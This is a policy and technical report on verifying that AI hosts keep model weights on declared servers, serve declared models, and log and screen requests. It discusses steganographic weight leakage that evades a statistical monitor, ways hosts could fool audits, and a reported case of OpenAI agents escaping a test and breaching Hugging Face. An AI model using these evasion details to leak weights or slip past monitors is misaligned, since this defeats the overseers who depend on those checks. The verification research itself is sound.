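The monitor raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 200. Under honest operation, the evidence doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitor runs. The researchers allow another one in 200 for error in measuring the honest rate, which limits the total chance of a false alarm to 1%. Their actual monitor averages seven such calculations, each with a different definition of a wide mismatch, and adjusts its stakes as it runs.

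In every run, the monitor caught the thief who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied. The monitor always caught this kind of leak at 0.0258 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but never caught a slightly faster one, at 0.0304 bits per token, on Qwen3-30B-A3B. That model's answers contained more wide mismatches even without hidden data, which masked the leak.

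At that undetected rate, a host sending 250 billion tokens a day would leak just under a gigabyte a day, and leaking a 1-terabyte model would take nearly three years. The tests stopped after 250 answers, so longer monitoring might catch the thief before the leak was complete. But a thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the encryption key, and a 256-bit key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

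The accomplice in these tests also relied on the host to report the model's probability for each token. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide these probabilities, and Google is phasing them out for its Gemini 3 models. The researchers expect that a thief could work without them, but more slowly. Hosts can make theft harder by generating the random numbers on a separate machine, so a thief who controls the main server doesn't know the seed. They can also cap how much data leaves a server, as Anthropic does according to Rinberg and his co-authors, and a cap works whatever code the thief uses.

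The 1% limit holds only while the prompts, model and equipment remain similar to those in the period used to measure honest behaviour. If the thief was already at work during that period, the monitor would treat the leak as normal. A company can take the measurement when it trusts its own servers, but a foreign government would have to take the host's word that nothing was leaking at the time.

### Which model is answering

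If Anthropic's account is right, some of Moonshot's customers asked Kimi a question, got an answer from Claude and couldn't tell. An inspector would face the same problem if a host had one model tested and then served another, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Hosts could also switch models to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to do this, including sending customers to a smaller model at busy times and storing the weights less precisely than advertised.

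| Check | What a pass shows | Main cost | Whom the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test from outside | The answers as a group resemble the declared model's | Many ordinary requests | Whoever supplies the answers for comparison |
| Activation fingerprint | The text and fingerprint fit the declared model | Rerunning a sample of answers | Whoever holds the weights and reruns them |
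| Shared-seed check | The declared model would have written this text with this seed | Rerunning a sample of answers | The same party, and whoever sets the seeds |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Someone with the declared weights did this calculation | Tens of times the original computation | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound |
| Hardware attestation | The declared software ran on a genuine chip | Some delay, and suitable chips | The chip maker or cloud company |

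A statistical test compares many answers from the hosted model with answers from a trusted copy. The inspector needs nothing from the host except an ordinary account. But a host could pass while sending a small share of requests to another model, or recognise the inspector's account and give it better service than other accounts.

Activation fingerprints provide evidence about which model produced a particular answer. While the model runs, the host records a compressed sample of its hidden states, or activations. A checker who has the weights puts the same text through the model and compares the results. Rinberg and his co-authors point out that a dishonest host could write the answer with another model, then run the finished text through the declared one to get a valid fingerprint. The checker would then learn only that the host has the declared model.

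Shared-seed checks avoid this weakness because the tokens have to match the seed. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed these checks in *DiFR* (2025), and they use the same scoring as the search for stolen weights. The method detected models with only 4 bits per weight, with an AUROC above 0.999 (1 is perfect separation) after 300 tokens of output. The host only had to send its normal answers. The same researchers' improved fingerprint reached that accuracy with as few as two tokens, but the host has to send the fingerprint as well.

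These results were best when the checker's equipment closely matched the host's. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for a mixture of chips and software, the shared-seed check still detected 4-bit compression and wrong seeds, but it sometimes missed smaller changes, such as a temperature off by 0.1. States would have to specify the equipment in a treaty or accept a less sensitive test.

A host can check its own servers by replaying answers. Outsiders could also use this method to check a service that claims to run an open-weight model, as long as the service gave them the seeds. It doesn't suit a foreign inspector checking a closed model, because the inspector would need a copy of the weights.

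### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The host first publishes a commitment, which is a short code computed from the model's weights. It can't later match that code to different weights. The host can then supply a proof that the model with the committed weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. The checker needs only the proof, the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

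Cryptographic proofs that a host ran the declared model have been slow to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's alternative checks a randomly chosen path through the network and takes milliseconds, but a host that cheated on a small part of the calculation could escape any one check.

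Full proofs have since become much cheaper. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on a single Nvidia chip. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation and cost about 6.4 cents per request of that length. However, each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights. He therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models.

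Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it has proved answers from a Llama 4 model with 400.7 billion parameters, though only in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks a single token. Song reports that this takes 71 to 93 times as much computation as processing the text once, which is all a trusted verification server has to do. Checking a closed model without giving anyone else the weights requires roughly this much computation.

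Both systems avoid the rounding problem by proving the calculations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which isn't the version that hosts normally serve. In one of Solberg's tests, the most likely next token was the same in both versions at 86.3% of positions. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals. The loss of quality may therefore be tolerable, but the host would have to switch its customers to the whole-number version for the proofs to cover the model they use. The start-up Attestable has raised $20 million to sell such proofs, and its system also relies partly on whole numbers, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

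Song tries to avoid the switch by proving random samples of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding in each one. On the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the calculation for every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit on skipped calculation from 50% to 10% would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. So far, Song has run the full system only on small models, and a proof for one with 600 million parameters took 450 seconds.

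An inspector could request proofs for only a random sample of answers. If 1% of a host's answers came from an undeclared model, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99), and the host couldn't produce a valid proof for that answer. At Sable's price, 460 proofs would cost less than $30, though proofs for a larger model would cost more. The inspector would have to choose the sample after the host had answered, from a complete log of its answers.

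In September 2026, Ansari judged that proofs for leading models needed five to ten more years of research and cost orders of magnitude too much for commercial use. That judgement now looks too pessimistic for an inspector who needs only a few hundred proofs, though it may be right about proving every answer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

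Song stresses that a proof shows the host has a valid record of the calculation, but not which machine did it. This limits how well proofs can verify the hosting commitment, however good they become, because a host could run the declared model on an undeclared server and still prove every answer.

### Attestation by hardware

Attestation ties an answer to a machine using an enclave, a protected area of the computer designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. When a program starts in the enclave, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the program. The hardware then signs a statement containing that hash and a second hash of the request and the answer. A checker confirms the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the program's hash with the approved program's hash.

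This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the checker has to trust whoever makes the hardware. Song notes that this includes trusting the maker's secret keys and its ability to stop information from leaking out of the enclave. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes using enclaves to check that services forwarding requests to AI models do so faithfully. It cites earlier work that broke enclaves by exploiting such leaks, and warns that attestation doesn't prove absolute security.

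Ansari thinks the main hosts could offer attestation within two or three years, and that the obstacle is the companies' product decisions, not the technology. He found that Google and Amazon already rent out enclaves, and that Nvidia documents a similar feature for two of its leading AI chips. But none of the four hosts he surveyed let customers check that a model was running in an enclave.

Attestation can also cover the safeguards around a model. If a host switched off its classifier for its own defence ministry, the declared model would still pass every identity test. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with AI agents. The researchers put the safeguard in an enclave together with the program that passes messages to and from the agent. The signed statement then shows that an answer went through the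 safeguard. When they altered the safeguard's code, the statement or the answer, the check detected the change every time.

On average, the enclave made the system 34% slower, and signing a statement took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, but still only 19 cents. These figures don't include running a large model in an enclave, because the agent used GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's ordinary service. The test therefore covered the safeguard and the address the program sent its requests to, but not the model that answered them. A host that runs both the safeguard and the model could put them in one attested program, and an inspector could then check that the declared classifier stood between customers and the declared model.

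The inspector still wouldn't know whether the safeguard worked. One of the safeguards in the test, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Jin and colleagues also require the safeguard's code to be public so that users can compute the expected hash, but a dishonest developer can then use the code to practise getting past the safeguard. A host would be reluctant to publish the classifier it uses to catch weapons designers. It might instead show the code to inspectors in private and let them compute the hash.

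Attestation is harder to use between rivals than between a company and its customers. China would have to accept signatures from American chip makers, which it might suspect of building in backdoors for American intelligence. The United States would have the same doubt about Chinese chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips.

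### A copy made before the checks began

A thief hides weights in a host's answers because there is no easier way to get them out, but the state where the host operates usually has one. Before the agreement took effect, its officials could order the company to hand over the weights on a few storage drives. The weights would not pass through the monitored traffic. The declared servers would go on running the declared model with its safeguards in place, so they would pass every one of these tests while the army used its own copy on servers that inspectors didn't know existed.

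## Whether one state could verify another's compliance

If the United States and China both accepted the hosting commitment and could each send inspectors to the other's hosts, the inspectors could learn a lot about the servers on the declared list from inference verification and attestation. They would still have to find out whether the list is complete, whether the customers are genuine, and what each host does for its own country's army. No two states have tried this, so the evidence comes from proposals, laboratory trials and the experience of nuclear inspectors.

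### Declared and undeclared computing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of RAND and four co-authors separate the computing that a state declares from the computing that it doesn't. They break the inspector's job into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as the state described it?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Are the declared data centres doing any other work?
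- Does the state have AI chips that it hasn't declared?

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false log entries but only 10% of hidden servers, a competent cheat would hide servers, and the chance of catching it would be close to 10%.

The framework covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. This suits an agreement about training large models, but running a finished model takes far less equipment. A 1-terabyte model would only just fit in the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, but 16 would run it comfortably. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each chip in a large data centre produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 16 chips would produce about 2.8 billion tokens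 a day, or 2.8 million answers of 1,000 tokens. A small installation would probably be less efficient, but even a tenth of that output, 280,000 answers a day, would be ample for a general staff. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous without running at large scale.

### Evidence from equipment

They propose six layers of verification, each meant to work without the others. Three use equipment and three rely on people.

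Inspectors could monitor AI chips most closely through security features built into them. Secure boot lets a chip start only if its system software matches an approved version. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for every answer, recording the model and prompt that produced it. An enclave can sign similar statements, but the operator chooses which work to run in it. If secure boot were permanent, the operator could not skip the certificate for a request it wanted to hide.

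Rival states would have good reason to doubt such chips. Baker and his co-authors cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps avoid this problem by monitoring the cables instead of the chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, at a point where the traffic is not encrypted. The device hashes each batch of prompts and answers. The foreign inspector receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the text. If the inspector later asks about a particular hash, the host has to produce the matching text and can't substitute an edited version. The host can't leave an exchange out of the log either,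 because the device hashed it as it passed.

The design doesn't require either side to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so the host can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the host hasn't altered the hashes. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

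A working device would make the logging clause much easier to verify, but Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built one. They expect a demonstration to take a few engineers a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much, but they point to existing network equipment that can filter traffic at full speed.

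Even with the taps in place, a host could hide data in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 chips could at worst leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to transfer a 1-terabyte model in under three days. The taps would also miss users inside the building. Officers could use terminals next to the servers and leave with their notes, so inspectors would also have to monitor the doors.

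Analog sensors measure physical signs of a chip's activity, such as the current it draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a trial of one such sensor. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. He fitted the detection program only to data from the declared work, which was inference and idling, then tested whether it could detect short bursts of training that interrupted the inference. It caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

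In earlier trials, researchers had taught a classifier to recognise training, so it could miss training disguised in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson reports that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98% accurate across nine types of chip but detected only 43% of one disguised form of training. Gargiulo and Kulp had a similar problem, which they largely solved with an additional test. If a monitor instead learns what the declared work looks like, the inspector doesn't have to anticipate every disguise, but the operator can cheat while the inspector is recording that work. In Kimpson's trial, adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording hid later training that ran alongside inference. The monitor still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with undisguised training would have thought it was working.

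The trial used one chip and a very small model of 168 million parameters. At the same false-alarm rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would produce nearly 23,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

For the hosting commitment, sensors could help reveal unlogged fine-tuning on a server that the host had declared for inference only. They would not help much with unlogged requests, because a request from the army probably draws about the same current as one from a surveying company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests restricting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips, so that the chips can still run inference but can't be part of a large training run. This would also do little to verify the hosting commitment, which is mostly about inference.

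### Evidence from people

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. States could begin using them with little new technology. They rely on the fact that it is hard to get a large group of people to keep a secret.

In a whistleblower programme, employees would see some of what their employer had declared and would regularly meet inspectors in person. An engineer might notice that the declared list of servers left out a room, or a safety reviewer might know of an account that the classifier never screened. Baker and his co-authors suggest anonymous reporting and financial rewards. In interviews, inspectors would look for contradictions between employees' accounts. They would keep to agreed questions so that they could not use the interviews to collect trade secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker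 and his co-authors advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

These methods work best when a violation needs many accomplices. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. Running a stolen or requisitioned copy might take a dozen people, and a security service could choose them for their loyalty. Baker and his co-authors doubt that these methods would be reliable for small deployments, and expect them to weaken as AI takes over more of the engineers' work.

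Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national governments. An intercepted message or a well-placed source might reveal a hidden server that no inspector would visit. However, a government may be unable to show its evidence to other states without exposing the source, and the accused state can deny the accusation, so the intelligence may convince only the state that collected it.

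### Test purchases

An inspector could also pose as a customer and use the public interface to apply for accounts with false documents, connect from a country the host doesn't serve, or send requests that the host has promised to refuse. If a host accepted 5% of false applicants, an inspector who submitted 60 false applications would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). Both states would have to authorise these tests, because hosts and prosecutors would otherwise treat them as fraud.

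Baker and his co-authors describe three limits of such checks. The public interface doesn't show what a host does for customers who never use it, such as a military hacking unit. A dishonest host might recognise the inspector from the prompts or the network address and behave well during the test. An inspector who gets a dangerous answer can't tell whether the safeguards failed or someone had removed them by fine-tuning.

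*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to make it harder for a host to behave well only during tests. The host first publishes a hash of its model. With every answer, it also sends the customer a commitment to the scores the model computed along the way. An auditor who has been acting as an ordinary customer then identifies themselves and immediately demands proof that the declared model produced those scores, which the host can no longer change. Storing the scores takes about a kilobyte per token, so a host that produces 250 billion tokens a day would accumulate about 250 terabytes daily, but it might not have to keep them for long because the auditor asks at once.

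Test purchases would probably be the cheapest way to verify the identity checks and screening on a publicly sold service, but they would not cover an army's private connection to the same model.

### Auditing a log without exposing it

A log detailed enough to settle an accusation will also contain people's medical questions, companies' source code and perhaps an army's plans, so no host could simply hand it to a foreign government. A confidential audit would need a record that the host can't rewrite, a random sample of that record, and a place where an inspector can examine the sample while learning very little beyond the result.

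Hashes can provide the record, as long as the treaty makes hosts keep the matching text until the time for an audit has passed.

The inspector would choose the sample only after receiving the hashes. If a fraction *f* of the records are false and the inspector checks *n* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That chance is almost the same whether the log holds a million records or a billion.

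Rarer violations take many more checks to detect. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records in the log were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If an army sent 200 disguised requests a day through a host handling 10 million, they would make up only 0.002% of the log. Three hundred checks would then have a 0.6% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would require about 150,000.

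Inspectors could do better by concentrating on likely hiding places. Suppose a host lists 500 accounts belonging to government bodies and defence contractors, and five of the entries are false. Inspectors who checked 300 entries at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false entry.

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every false record checked. If half of the false records passed inspection, 300 checks of a log with 1% false records would catch at least one 78% of the time instead of 95%. The requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude would have been even harder to spot, since the text was genuine and only the customer's name was wrong. The calculation also applies only to declared records, so checking every entry would not reveal requests to an undeclared copy of the model.

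The inspector and the host could examine the sample in what Baker and his co-authors call a trusted cluster. The inspector supplies and secures the computers, while the host controls everything that leaves the building. The host brings in the sampled text, a program tests it, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. An AI agent could do the testing instead and follow up anything suspicious. The two sides could erase its memory afterwards, which they can't do with a human inspector.

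Short answers can still reveal secrets. If an inspector could ask whether any prompt mentioned a particular submarine, a "yes" would be valuable intelligence. The host would therefore want to approve the inspector's tests in advance, but it could then prepare for them.

Enclaves might replace the special building if both sides trusted the chips. Britain's AI Security Institute has used enclaves to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot examined a model rather than a customer log, and the participants were all on good terms.

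The host could also doctor the evidence it gives inspectors. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer that answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Seeing the model's hidden layers helped the auditor detect the switch far more than additional queries or computing did. They tested this on 1,500 small classifiers they had trained, so the result may not hold for a leading language model. If it does, it is a reason to let a program inside the trusted cluster read the model's internals, even if no foreign inspector sees them.

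Companies have been reluctant to allow even much less access than that. After OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigation was limited to seven agreed questions, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A rival government would want fewer restrictions than these, and OpenAI would have more reason to refuse.

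### Customers the state wants to protect

Under the hosting commitment, a host may serve its own army but must identify it, log its use and screen its requests, as with any other customer. A defence ministry might let inspectors know that it has an account, but it would be much less willing to send its plans to a building full of its rival's computers, even if the only output were "pass" or "fail".

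States might therefore exempt military accounts from the audit, but a rival would worry most about those accounts. They could instead agree that inspectors will never see military text and will rely on attestation that an agreed classifier screened each request. The two states would still have to agree on what the classifier blocks. Baker and his co-authors point out that inspectors can check a rule only if it refers to measurable properties of models, data or code. States could perhaps write such a rule against helping to design a nuclear warhead, but it is hard to see how they could write one against helping to plan a war of aggression.

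The identification clause has a similar weakness, because the state under inspection issues the customers' credentials. Inspectors could visit a random sample of customers to check that they exist and do the work they claim. These visits would expose a customer that was only an empty office, but not a real engineering institute that passed the model's answers to the army, or a domestic reseller that the authorities chose to ignore.

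Inspectors could have the training file and test results for every listed version of a model and still miss an unlisted version that the host had trained on servers it had declared for research. The leading hosts also develop models and train them all the time, so signs of training are suspicious only on servers reserved for customers. States might have to require hosts to keep research and customer workloads on separate machines, which would be expensive because companies move chips between the two as demand changes.

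### How the hosts' own tools would fare against a state

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by which hosts could monitor, verify and control how people use models, and found that 15 already have a commercial foundation. He expected two more within two or three years and thought another two needed five to ten years of research. He rated the last, measuring the energy that each request uses, as speculative.

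Thirteen of the 20 measures were adequate against an unskilled user. Against a highly capable state that runs the servers, 17 were inadequate and three gave partial protection: attestation by enclaves, signatures on a model's calls to other software, and limits on how much each customer can use.

Most of the mechanisms fail against such a state because they need the host's cooperation, and a state can run a model on its own servers, outside any platform's logs and filters. Ansari gives usage limits partial credit because a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. An army does not need that scale, so the rating looks generous here.

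The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. Ansari relied on documentation from four American hosts, and did not test the tools or include any Chinese host. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms for readiness and agreed on five. The resulting kappa score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, but it falls to 0.53 if near misses get no credit. This check covered only readiness, so it does not support the ratings against hostile states.

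The conclusion about states is still plausible, but it applies only to hosts' tools, because the 20 mechanisms don't include informants, spies or inspectors who count chips. In a companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari rates physical inspection as the only verification method ready to use now. Ansari also thinks states could get more out of attestation and signed records by setting up a joint authority to check the signatures.

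### Looking for undeclared copies

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips, rather than searching for secret data centres, to find copies of a model made before monitoring began, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centres, install cameras to make sure no one removed any, and track new chips from the factory. They could start with existing technology if both states let them in.

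Counting chips looks unlikely to be precise enough to verify a hosting commitment. Baker and his co-authors cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Even if inspectors could account for 99.9% of them, about 4,000 would be missing, enough to run 250 copies of a model on 16 chips each. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers agreements that check only computing above a threshold, and it leaves out consumer graphics chips. A threshold makes sense for training, but one high enough to spare universities and small companies would probably allow a 16-chip copy too.

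Inspectors would have a better chance of finding a large installation. At the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume, 1,000 chips could produce about 173 billion tokens a day, enough to analyse intercepted messages on a national scale. An installation that size needs a building, a power supply and technicians, so satellite images, suppliers' records or an informant might reveal it. Inspectors could then ask for an explanation, demand a visit, or insist that the site shut down while they investigated. The treaty could make refusing a visit a violation in itself.

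Inspectors can't prove that a state has no old copies, but they could try to prevent new ones. The treaty could require taps, cameras and guards at the data centre where a developer trains its next model, installed before training begins and there are any new weights to steal. A state could keep its copies of older models, but these would fall further behind as monitored models improved. This is probably the most promising form of the first clause, though a company would have to let a rival state's inspectors into its most secret building while it did its most sensitive work.

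### The six clauses compared

The confidence ratings below are judgements about how well each check would work against a state determined to cheat. The table marks ratings that depend on equipment nobody has built yet.

| Clause | How inspectors could check | How a state would cheat | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay on declared servers | Taps, cameras, chip tracking and intelligence | Copy the weights before monitoring begins and run them on a few hidden chips | Low for existing models; moderate for new ones monitored from the start of training, if the taps work |
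| The host identifies customers | Test purchases and visits to sampled customers | Use a genuine civilian body as a front, or tolerate resellers | Moderate for ordinary customers; low for those the state protects |
| The host logs use | Hashes from taps and random samples | Put users inside the building, or send requests to an undeclared copy | Low today; fairly high for traffic through the cables once the taps exist |
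| The host screens requests | Test purchases and attestation of the classifier | Exempt the army or give it a private connection | Moderate for the public service; low for military use |
| The host monitors changes to the model | Training files, test results and power sensors | Tune the model on research servers, or corrupt the sensors' reference recording | Low |
| Outsiders can audit | Access to sites, staff and a trusted cluster | Delay, redact, or claim military secrecy | High that inspectors would notice a refusal; low that they would get all the access they need |

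## What current law asks of hosts, and why states might agree or refuse

Parts of the hosting commitment already appear in national law. European rules require developers of the most capable models to protect the weights and report serious incidents, and Chinese rules require hosts to identify their users. American rules have mostly dealt with chips. Each government wrote its rules for its own purposes, and few of these rules give foreign governments a way to check that hosts obey.

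### The American control on closed weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first American export control on model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support cyber operations and mass surveillance. The rule covered closed weights from models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Sending such weights to any country required a licence or an exemption.

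Companies from the United States and 18 allies could send weights to most of the world without a licence if the recipient stored them in a facility that met specified security standards. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not receive them. The storage condition resembles the first clause of the hosting commitment, because a developer that wanted to run its model in Singapore would have had to protect the weights there.

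*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the bureau's long-standing view that a company does not export software when it lets foreigners use it on an American server. This view applies only if the users cannot download the software or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. On that view, a customer in Jakarta could query a hosted model without anything being exported, but sending the model's weights to Jakarta would be an export.

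The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. A developer could therefore avoid the control by publishing its model's weights, and closed models would have been released from control as published ones caught up. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption for published weights but finds no clearly workable alternative, partly because American courts have treated computer code as constitutionally protected speech.

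BIS claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere in the world on chips subject to its export controls, which covered nearly all advanced chips. In theory, a Chinese developer would have needed an American licence to send its closed weights abroad, but could have published them without one. The law firm Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would even learn of this requirement, let alone comply with it.

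Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after industry and American allies protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 and removed the export classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The government can still act against particular models, as it did when it briefly imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, lifting them at the end of June 2026.

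### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

The repeal came as part of a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule is aimed at developers that rent chips and is not a control on hosted models, though it is easy to mistake for one. A Chinese developer that rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia can train or run whatever it likes on them, while one with a Claude account gets only Claude's answers.

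The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The same applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to further chips. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

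"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. The rule may seriously hinder a Chinese company that wants to train a leading model or serve millions of people from abroad. But the 16 chips that would run a 1-terabyte model are 2% of the threshold, so a small office could rent them unless another rule barred it as a customer.

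Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not subject to its controls. Wiley's lawyers think the new rule narrows that position without overturning it. A company that buys billions of tokens from a hosted model indirectly uses many chips, so a host with large Chinese customers would be wise to take legal advice.

### Identifying customers under American law

The November rule also requires data centres to investigate who their customers are and who owns them. This would expose a shell company like the one that Anthropic linked to MiniMax, if the data centre investigated thoroughly enough. An earlier rule, in force since January 2026, attached a similar condition to sales of chips such as the H200 to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS considers these sales case by case, but only with certified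 know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department had gone further, proposing that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyber attacks. But the proposal covered services on which customers run software they choose themselves, so it did not apply to someone who only sends questions to a hosted model.

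Ansari explains why rules for computing providers do not transfer easily to companies that host models. He cites a proposal by Egan and Heim to make computing providers identify customers who develop advanced AI. Those customers are few, and they book large jobs that last for weeks. A model host handles a huge number of small requests, many sent by programs, so a rule that is manageable for computing providers could be very burdensome for model hosts.

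The November rule lists "algorithmic theft" among the threats that advanced computing could support, but it requires licences for chips, not for accounts with AI hosts. It could make training on copied answers harder for Chinese companies that depend on chips abroad. It does not require hosts to look for customers who are collecting those answers.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

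- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because no date has been set for the audit itself. None of the dated promises concerns customers' identities or logs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit if accreditation were required. But a foreign government would have good reason to ask the same question about an auditor the host had chosen. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports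 that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force.

The officials who supervise it represent important customers of the companies concerned. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the government's AI task force, and one of its vice-chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who handled the dispute with Anthropic. They may be well qualified to judge the risks, but China would hardly trust them to report a prohibited military use.

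The government's reviews of new models are even harder to check from outside. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which a group of AI policy advocates sent to Trump in September, asked him to publish the voluntary framework for these reviews. It objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models. A Chinese inspector could not check a host's conduct against unpublished rules.

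### Reporting duties in California and Europe

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition is too narrow to have covered the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. That makes sense for a public safety law, but an arms inspector would want to know about the theft before anyone used the weights.

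The European Union's AI Act comes closer. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and the equipment that holds it, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can sign an official code of practice to help show that they comply. The code gives them five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

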